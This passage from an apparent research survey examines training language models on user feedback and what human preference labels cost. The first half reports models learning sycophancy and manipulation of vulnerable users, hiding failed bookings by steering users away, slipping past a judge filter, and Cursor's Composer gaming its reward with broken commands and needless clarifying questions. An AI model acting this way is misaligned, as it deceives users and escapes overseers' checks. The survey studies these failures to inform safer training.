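Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep training on user feedback while avoiding the harm. One was to mix safety training into every iteration, using the public comparisons that Bai's group had collected and a second dataset, PKU SafeRLHF. This did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy-style setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training set. This is likely because these datasets contain few users like the exploitable ones, so a policy can learn to behave safely on the safety data and still harm exploitable users.

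The other was to have a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, remove problematic conversations before training. They compared four versions:

- a general instruction to flag harmful behavior;
- a written set of principles;
- a five-point harm scale, with removal above 2;
- a general instruction, with flagged conversations kept as thumbs-down examples.

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best, and their benefits didn't add up when versions were combined. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The judge missed this even though it was shown the failed tool call and its instructions listed hiding errors as a form of deception.

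The selection procedure helps explain the failure. The judge removes conversations it detects as harmful, and training then reinforces the best-rated of the rest, which favors answers that please the user and that the judge does not flag. In the therapy-style and political settings, the judge removed most of the overtly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline cases that remained. The judge is in effect a second rater, so the policy can learn to exploit its errors as well as those of users.

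### Benchmarks that missed the change

The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks. The tests covered sycophancy, such as whether a user's hint changes the answer to a quiz question, and toxic language in sentence completions. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores did not differ. Mixing in safety data improved some models' scores on these tests without making them less harmful in the therapy-style setting.

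The learned behavior carried over to sub-environments the model had never seen, and a model trained to give bad advice on risky choices also lied about bookings. The benchmarks contained few prompts that would have triggered the behavior.

### How realistic the simulation is

Williams and colleagues did not test on real users, since repeatedly deploying such models would have been expensive and probably unethical. They also designed the feedback to be exploitable. The booking tool always fails, and users who take the risk always enjoy the result, which the researchers concede is unrealistic. They claim that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings but do not estimate how often it does. They consider it enough that a small minority of real users give such feedback. Wen and colleagues' study with human evaluators, covered in the previous section, lends some support from lower-stakes tasks.

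The simulation also produced more feedback than real users would, because the rating model scored every conversation, while most users press neither button. A developer with real data might need far more conversations before training picked up the preferences of a 2% minority.

Williams and colleagues used a basic training method, and they expect that stronger optimization, especially better exploration, would make the manipulation more effective. The favorite-color result is slight evidence for this. They suggest that the word "gullible" made the safety-trained model more careful, so it sampled fewer harmful answers that users could reward. Deliberate exploration would weaken that accidental protection. They also expected longer conversations to make manipulation worse, but training on up to ten turns was too unstable to show this.

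### When the model can't see who wants approval

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied the case where users' wishes are hidden. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in an existing setup for empathetic chatbots, where the reward is based on a simulated user's emotional reaction. Some of these users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of such users from 0 to 50% (it is 24.6% in the original setup), then tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit's verdict was that the poster was at fault in half of the posts and not at fault in the other half.

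The original model told 34% of the at-fault authors that they were not to blame. This rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of approval-seeking users, and it barely changed when training included none. The model also became more likely to tell authors who were not at fault that they were right, so it agreed with both groups more often but still distinguished them as well as before.

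Asking the model for honesty barely helped. When authors who were at fault asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong, approval rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points when they didn't ask.

When the training prompt stated the user's hidden goal, the model approved of at least 96% of the users who wanted approval, whoever was at fault, and usually became stricter with the others. This is the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Removing information about users therefore prevents targeting but spreads the harm across users. The averaging formula predicts this spread for a behavior that the base model already shows a third of the time, because a small rise in average reward is enough to make it more common.

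These users were also simulated, and a standard sycophancy benchmark again showed almost no change. The researchers could use six publicly released chatbots trained for empathy, and five of them agreed more often than their base models did with at-fault authors who had asked for honesty. These chatbots differ from their base models in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mix of users.

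### The GPT-4o update

The most prominent production case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

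The GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory had a broad effect. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, gave the simpler explanation that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

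OpenAI's checks before launch missed the model's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial liked the new model, but thumbs ratings were among the trial's main measures, so the trial favored the same agreeableness that training had rewarded. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the user data were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the metrics are good.

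The ChatGPT case is good evidence that user approval can push a deployed model toward flattery, and that ordinary tests can miss it. It doesn't show how much of the change came from the ratings, because OpenAI has not published a training run without them. The case also differs from the 2% experiment because the behavior was obvious enough across ChatGPT for OpenAI to notice it within days.

### Code editors

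Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, retrains on user behavior much more often. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability $p$ of being accepted, its expected reward is

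$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The training method requires samples from the current policy, and Cursor therefore puts each new version into use and collects its data within 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. The gain came mostly from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which the reward encourages.

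Acceptance rate alone can be a misleading measure. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that training its coding assistant, Copilot, to maximize acceptance rate could favor many short, simple suggestions. GitHub then added other measures, including how many accepted characters users kept in their code. Cursor's full reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion.

In March 2026, Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands on its own. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that they could check a new version for regressions and release it as often as every five hours. In controlled trials with users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

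Cursor also reports two ways the model exploited its reward. Cursor had originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as negative examples. Part of the reward also depended on the edits the model made, and the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. This would have sharply reduced how often it edited anything, but Cursor's engineers noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

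Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but also harder to hide, since people trying to get work done will object. That is plausible for code that visibly breaks, but much less convincing for flattery or for failures that users can't see. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want. Both reported exploits used gaps in how Cursor turned behavior into rewards and did not rely on fooling users, so they provide little evidence about manipulation.

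### Social chatbots

Meta's social chatbots are closer to the settings in the simulation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's explicit goal was engagement, measured by how many users chatted with the characters and how much. In week-long controlled trials, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved both measures.

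Meta trained models to predict user signals such as a thumbs-up or a reply within ten minutes, but its main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences because Nie and colleagues found the user signals noisy even after extensive filtering. They eventually used only those two predictions, to help select training examples, and they regard how to use user signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open question. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o supports this caution, since the model's sycophancy arose when user ratings weakened the main reward signal.

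The reward model scored version 12's answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of cases on prompts from user traffic, but in only 43.7% on internal prompts. Version 12 failed in the trial with real users, where the number who engaged hardly changed and the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model, a problem described in the first section, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

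Live users exposed that error because the reward model had failed to predict their behavior. They could not have exposed answers that kept them chatting but harmed them, because Meta measured success by engagement. Meta ran separate safety checks, and the model became much better at following instructions over the project.

### How far production confirms the simulation

Williams and colleagues' experiment assumes that some real users approve of answers that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found evidence for this among users of Anthropic's Claude. In data from users who submitted ratings, conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions, received a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who sent personal messages drafted by the model later regretted it, which fits the concern that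 users give ratings too early.

This evidence is observational and measures the potential for harm more than harm itself. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may want to defer to the model. But their results don't depend on a simulated user who was instructed to like bad advice.

The production cases support the simulation's broader claims that user approval can reward the wrong behavior and that standard checks can miss it, but none is a reported instance of a model learning to single out a vulnerable minority. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take very harmful actions occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. They suggest that such training could have been responsible in one of these cases, but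 did not test this.

The lack of reported targeting is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the problems OpenAI, Cursor and Meta describe showed up in overall behavior or average metrics. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 of a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations. If a model gave D only to users in that group, an auditor would have to read about 900 random answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

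Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting flagged answers to the kinds of prompts used in training, which contain the cues that trigger the behavior. Judge models could recognize overt harm in these answers but often missed subtle steering. Outside evaluators usually lack such prompts, so in practice only the developer can do this check.

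## The cost of human comparisons in every round

Feedback from users costs a developer almost nothing, but the developer can't control who gives it or how carefully. Paid raters offer that control, but the developer has to pay them for new comparisons in every round. In the periodic baseline that Asghari and colleagues tested, each round had 400 batches of 64 comparisons, or 25,600 in total. A reward model rated them, but people would have needed well over 1,000 hours to do the same work.

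### Llama 2's weekly batches

Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes the company's collection of human preferences in unusual detail. Raters wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, chose one and rated on a four-step scale how strongly they preferred it.

Meta collected the 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. Meta attributes the growth to new raters joining and experienced ones working faster. At three minutes per comparison, the last batch alone would take about 12,500 hours, or a full-time week for more than 300 people.

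The work also got harder. Raters started with simple prompts and moved on to complex ones, and the average example grew from 547 tokens to 1,008. As the model improved, raters more often had to choose between two good answers, and the share of near-ties rose sharply. Close comparisons need more votes, since halving the difference between two rewards quadruples the number needed to detect it.

Meta trained five successive chat models with RLHF, roughly one for every three batches of comparisons. It collected new comparisons on the latest model before each tuning iteration to keep the reward model accurate.

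The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no comparable information in Meta's follow-up work on how the company used its preference data. Since then, much of the public detail has come from openly released datasets.

### The price of one comparison

Cost estimates for short texts roughly agree. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) cites an earlier figure of about three minutes per human evaluation, or $0.75 at $15 an hour. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) uses Google Cloud's rate of $0.11 per 50 words to estimate $0.67 for a comparison of two summaries. The $0.67 estimate excludes the cost of training raters and the higher pay of experts.

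Raters need more time to compare longer material. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, describes 40,476 comparisons. The average one has about 2,600 characters of earlier conversation and two answers of 1,700 characters each, roughly 1,000 words in all, which take about four minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Raters also wrote a short justification and could search the web to check facts. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), raters compared answers about long videos, and their median times ranged from 7 to 11 minutes, even though a language model had already picked out the key moments.

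Pay varies too. Raters earned about $8 an hour for *PlaylistEval* and about $15 for *CommunityBench* (2026), which had three people judge each pair.

Very low prices can mean that researchers underestimated how long the work would take. A survey for *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) paid $1.45 for 20 choices, which the researchers expected to take 10 minutes. Workers took 26 minutes on average, so they earned $3.33 an hour instead of the expected $8.70.

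### Checking the raters

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they chose the same answer only 68% of the time. If every rater has a stable favorite in each pair and the same chance of picking it each time, a 68% repeat rate implies that this chance is about 80%. A majority of three such votes would match the favorite about 90% of the time, at three times the cost of a single vote.

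Careful checking takes much more work, as NVIDIA's projects show. For HelpSteer2 (2024), up to five people rated each sample, and the vendor put every rating through at least two human reviews. Agreement was low at first but reached a kappa of 0.706 for helpfulness (kappa is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement). For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues used three to five raters per comparison, kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped comparisons where even those three differed widely. The resulting kappa of 0.89 is partly due to this filtering.

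Filtering by agreement can also remove correct votes. In the four-response example, most raters liked D, the answer with the invented source. If one rater in five notices the invention, that rater is the outlier, and the filter removes the only correct vote.

Recruiting raters also adds to the cost. More than 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3, and its released comparisons contain about 121,000 ratings, fewer than 20 per person. An hour of paid training for each rater at $15 would add about $0.80 to the price of each rating, doubling it.

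### A budget for 25,600 comparisons

The table gives the cost of one round at three minutes per rating and $15 an hour, assuming that 15.5% of ratings fail the checks, as in the study with 972 judgments.

| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One rating per pair | 1,280 hours | $19,200 |
| Replacing discarded ratings | 15.5% discarded | $3,500 |
| Two more ratings per pair | Same pay and discard rate | $45,500 |
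| Sixteen answers per prompt | 409,600 answers at $0.0013 | $550 |
| Fine-tuning | $1.75 per 10,000 examples | $4 |

The total is about $69,000, almost all of it for rating. If each rating took 7 to 11 minutes, as in *PlaylistEval*, the rating alone would cost between $159,000 and $250,000.

The two computing costs in the table are rough estimates. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) puts the computing cost of processing one sample at about $0.00013, and the table uses ten times that amount because writing an answer takes more computation than scoring one. The fine-tuning figure comes from *Balancing the Budget* (2025), in which an 8-billion-parameter model took about an hour to train on 10,000 examples with a method that updates few of its weights. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model costs far more, but even at a hundred times the price, retraining a model of that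 size would cost about $450.

The budget leaves out the vendor's margin, rater training, reviews and prompt writing. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a reason to include prompts in the budget. When the researchers raised the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50%, overall performance fell noticeably, which they attribute to a shortage of high-quality prompts.

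### One large round or eight small ones

Splitting the 25,600 comparisons into eight rounds of 3,200 leaves the rating cost unchanged, but it changes how long the work takes and which model's answers the raters see.

With three ratings per pair and replacements, the full round takes about 4,500 hours, or one week for 114 full-time raters. The same raters would finish a small round in about five hours. After each round, someone has to check the ratings, refit the reward model, train the policy and generate new answers. If that takes two working days, one large round takes seven working days and eight small ones take 21. If the raters keep working during those two days, they complete three more small rounds on answers from an outdated policy.

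Small rounds are still useful because each policy exposes new errors. In the running example, about 100 labels were enough to correct B's score. The remaining labels in a large round would mostly confirm that correction, and the next policy's errors would stay hidden until someone trained it. Asghari and colleagues note that periodic retraining helps more as the rounds shrink, but training new models from scratch each time becomes computationally burdensome. Their algorithm instead updates the existing models after every 64 choices.

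The simulated rater answers immediately, so the experiment leaves out the delay that human raters would add. A person would need about three hours to make 64 comparisons. If 64 raters share them, each of the 400 batches still takes as long as its slowest rater. That schedule would leave little time for several people to review every rating.

The answers in HelpSteer3 came from models that were popular when annotation began in August 2024, and NVIDIA released the data in March 2025. A developer who trains on the data learns from comparisons of other models' answers, and those models were already at least seven months old by then.

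One possible compromise is to collect small batches first and larger ones later, as Meta did for Llama 2. Early policies probably make the most obvious errors, which a few labels can correct, while later policies produce responses of similar quality that take many labels to rank. However, Meta attributes the growth in batch size to staffing and did not test this schedule against others.

### Where a tenfold gain would matter

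Asghari and colleagues' algorithm needed a tenth as many labels as offline training to match its results. The next table shows how much money a similar gain would save in one round for each type of rater. The language-model price is an estimate from *RLAIF vs. RLHF*.

| Raters | Price per pair | 25,600 pairs | 2,560 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crowdworker at $15 an hour | $0.75 | $19,200 | $1,920 |
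| Three crowdworkers at $15 an hour, 11 minutes each | $8.25 | $211,200 | $21,120 |
| A language model | $0.06 | $1,536 | $154 |

Efficient exploration is worth the most where labels are expensive. With a language model as the rater, it saves less than $1,400, and a developer can label everything instead. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives an example from hate-speech detection, a simpler task than comparing answers. GPT-5.2 labeled a pool of almost 26,000 comments for $28, while 530 human labels, chosen to be informative, cost $44.

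A developer could also use the savings to get better labels. For the original $19,200, each of the 2,560 comparisons could get 30 minutes of a rater's time instead of three. That may be enough time to look up D's source and find that it doesn't exist.

No one has measured the tenfold gain with human raters, and Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work at twofold to fivefold. The cost of writing guidelines and training raters also wouldn't shrink in proportion.

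### Returns to more labels

Meta trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of its weekly data. Larger models and more comparisons generally improved accuracy, which had not leveled off when the project ended. This accuracy measures only the reward model, although Meta regards it as one of the most important proxies for the chat model's final performance.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) examined both stages in *Does RLHF Scale?*, using policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters. They trained the reward model on a math dataset with 11,000 questions, varying either the number of questions or the number of solutions per question, and tested it by having it pick the best of up to 64 answers to new problems. More data of either kind helped, but new questions helped more than extra solutions to the same ones, and the gains were nearly linear in the number of questions. This suggests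 spending a human labeling budget on new prompts before more answers to old ones, though the labels in this experiment recorded whether a solution was correct, not what people preferred.

In policy training with more than 200,000 prompts, the predicted reward kept rising, but scores on most reasoning benchmarks improved quickly and then flattened. Larger policies also gained less from the same reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain was 4.4% for the smallest policy and 1.9% for the largest.

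Asghari and colleagues cite this study as evidence that much more preference data brings only insignificant gains, but the 200,000 prompts had no new human labels, because a fixed reward model scored every answer. The flattening fits the coverage problem from the first section, in which optimization uses up what a reward model has learned, and Hou and colleagues name errors in the reward model as a possible cause. The results support spending on the reward model's data instead of on longer optimization, although Hou and colleagues did not test repeated collection.

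HelpSteer3 provides similar evidence for human preferences. It has more than four times as many comparisons as its predecessor, and a reward model trained on it scored 82.4% on the benchmark RM-Bench, about ten points above the previous best. The new data also covered more subjects and languages and came from specialists, so volume alone can't explain the gain.

More labels don't help if the candidate answers leave out what people want. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 language models. People's preferences varied widely, for instance in whether they preferred secular or traditional answers and in how much they valued personal autonomy over security. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers sampled from a model included none that expressed traditional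 values or none that stressed security.

The researchers found an inexpensive remedy, which was to prompt a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded one rose from 30% to 53%. Preference training on these sets captured such preferences much better than training on answers sampled in the ordinary way from 21 models. The researchers then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. The method explores deliberately without estimating uncertainty. It works here because the models could already write the missing answers when prompted to, so it wouldn't help with answers that a model can't write.

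### Mixing old labels with a few new ones

Most projects reduce the cost of a round by reusing earlier comparisons, as Xiong and colleagues did in their hybrid run. Meta relied on public comparisons while its own raters were getting started. It kept those comparisons in its training data because they did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit.

Reusing data from earlier rounds matters for the policy too. Meta trained the third version of its chat model only on answers from the second, and the new version got worse at some tasks, such as rhyming poems. Later versions also learned from the best answers of all earlier ones. Meta reports that this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

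*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* describes another kind of hybrid, in which people label about 15% of the data and the reward model labels the rest itself. The paper's estimated cost is $0.10 per example, compared with $0.67 if people label everything. In a round of 25,600 pairs, people would label 3,840.

Splitting the labeling between people and a reward model works only if developers refit the model to the human labels before it labels the remaining pairs. Suppose people label 15% of the 1,000 pairs from the policy that mostly produces B, about 375 of which compare A with B, and the old reward model labels the rest. In the comparisons of A with B, people choose B 35% of the time and the old model chooses it 60% of the time, so B wins about 56% of the pooled labels. Its score falls only from 1 to 0.85, and the next policy still produces B 13% of the time. If the developers refit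 the model first, the 56 human comparisons of A with B are usually enough to correct the score, and the refitted model can label the rest without bringing the error back.

### Simulated raters

The most common way to save money is to replace all the human labelers with a model. At $0.06 per label, a round of 25,600 comparisons costs about $1,500, takes hours and needs no recruitment. Most of the experiments in the earlier sections did this.

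| Result | Who labeled the comparisons | Who scored the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, mixed data against early data | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers |
| Guo and colleagues, online against offline DPO | PaLM 2-L | Human raters and an automatic judge |
| Dong and colleagues, three rounds of iterative DPO | A fixed reward model | Benchmarks, some with a GPT judge |
| Xie and colleagues, XPO against iterative DPO | A fixed preference model | Benchmarks, some with a GPT judge |
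| Asghari and colleagues, tenfold label efficiency | A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same reward model |

Only the first row shows what fresh human labels add. The experiments in the other rows test whether a loop efficiently transfers a fixed model's judgments to a policy.

A fixed simulated rater is trained on comparisons that people made before the new policy existed, so it has its own coverage gaps. The three-term formula from the section on rater error still applies, with the simulated rater in place of people. The overvaluing term is now the gap between the simulated rater's reward and the intended one, averaged over the new policy's outputs, and new labels don't change it. The reward model can learn to predict the simulated rater perfectly while the simulated rater is wrong about the policy's answers, and the loop can't detect that error.

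Using a larger model as the labeler helps to the extent that it generalizes better, which probably explains much of the gain Guo and colleagues got from using PaLM 2-L.

### AI labels against human labels

On ordinary answers, language models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *TaP* (2025) compared labels on 300 random samples and found close to 80% agreement between people, similar agreement between people and language models (90% in the best case), and more than 90% agreement among language models. Models can agree with one another and still be wrong, because models with similar training can share the same mistakes.

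The averages also hide weaknesses. In *HRLAIF* (2024), GPT-3.5's labels on math problems were only 56% accurate, and a multi-stage procedure raised this to 80%. The automatic judges in *PlaylistEval* favored answers based on their position on the page, but the human raters did not. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. A policy that learns from such a judge could raise its score just by sounding more like the judge.

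Agreement with human raters is also easier to reach on random samples than on the answers that optimization produces. The loop depends on agreement on those optimized answers, and the evidence for it is thinner and less favorable. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from every weekly batch, so its test sets include answers from successive versions of the chat model. GPT-4 matched the raters' choices on 58.6% of the helpfulness comparisons, against 63.2% for the reward model trained on Meta's own labels. On safety, the figures were 58.1% and 64.5%. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but raters are inconsistent on close pairs, which limits how often any judge can agree with them.

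*RLAIF vs. RLHF* also found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones. A policy trained on both won 48% of comparisons with a policy trained on human labels alone, or 46% after a correction for length. In the more extreme case described earlier, Oh and colleagues' simulated rater kept preferring a model whose answers had become empty.

Developers can check a simulated rater cheaply by having people relabel a few of the pairs in each round. With 400 pairs and three ratings each, this costs about $900 at $0.75 per rating and measures agreement to within about two percentage points (one standard error). If agreement drops from one round to the next, the policy may have moved beyond what the simulated rater can judge, or the answers may have become more alike, as they did for Llama 2. The check is therefore more reliable on pairs where people have a strong preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward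 Modeling*, raters repeated 74% of their strong choices after three days but only 59% of their slight ones.
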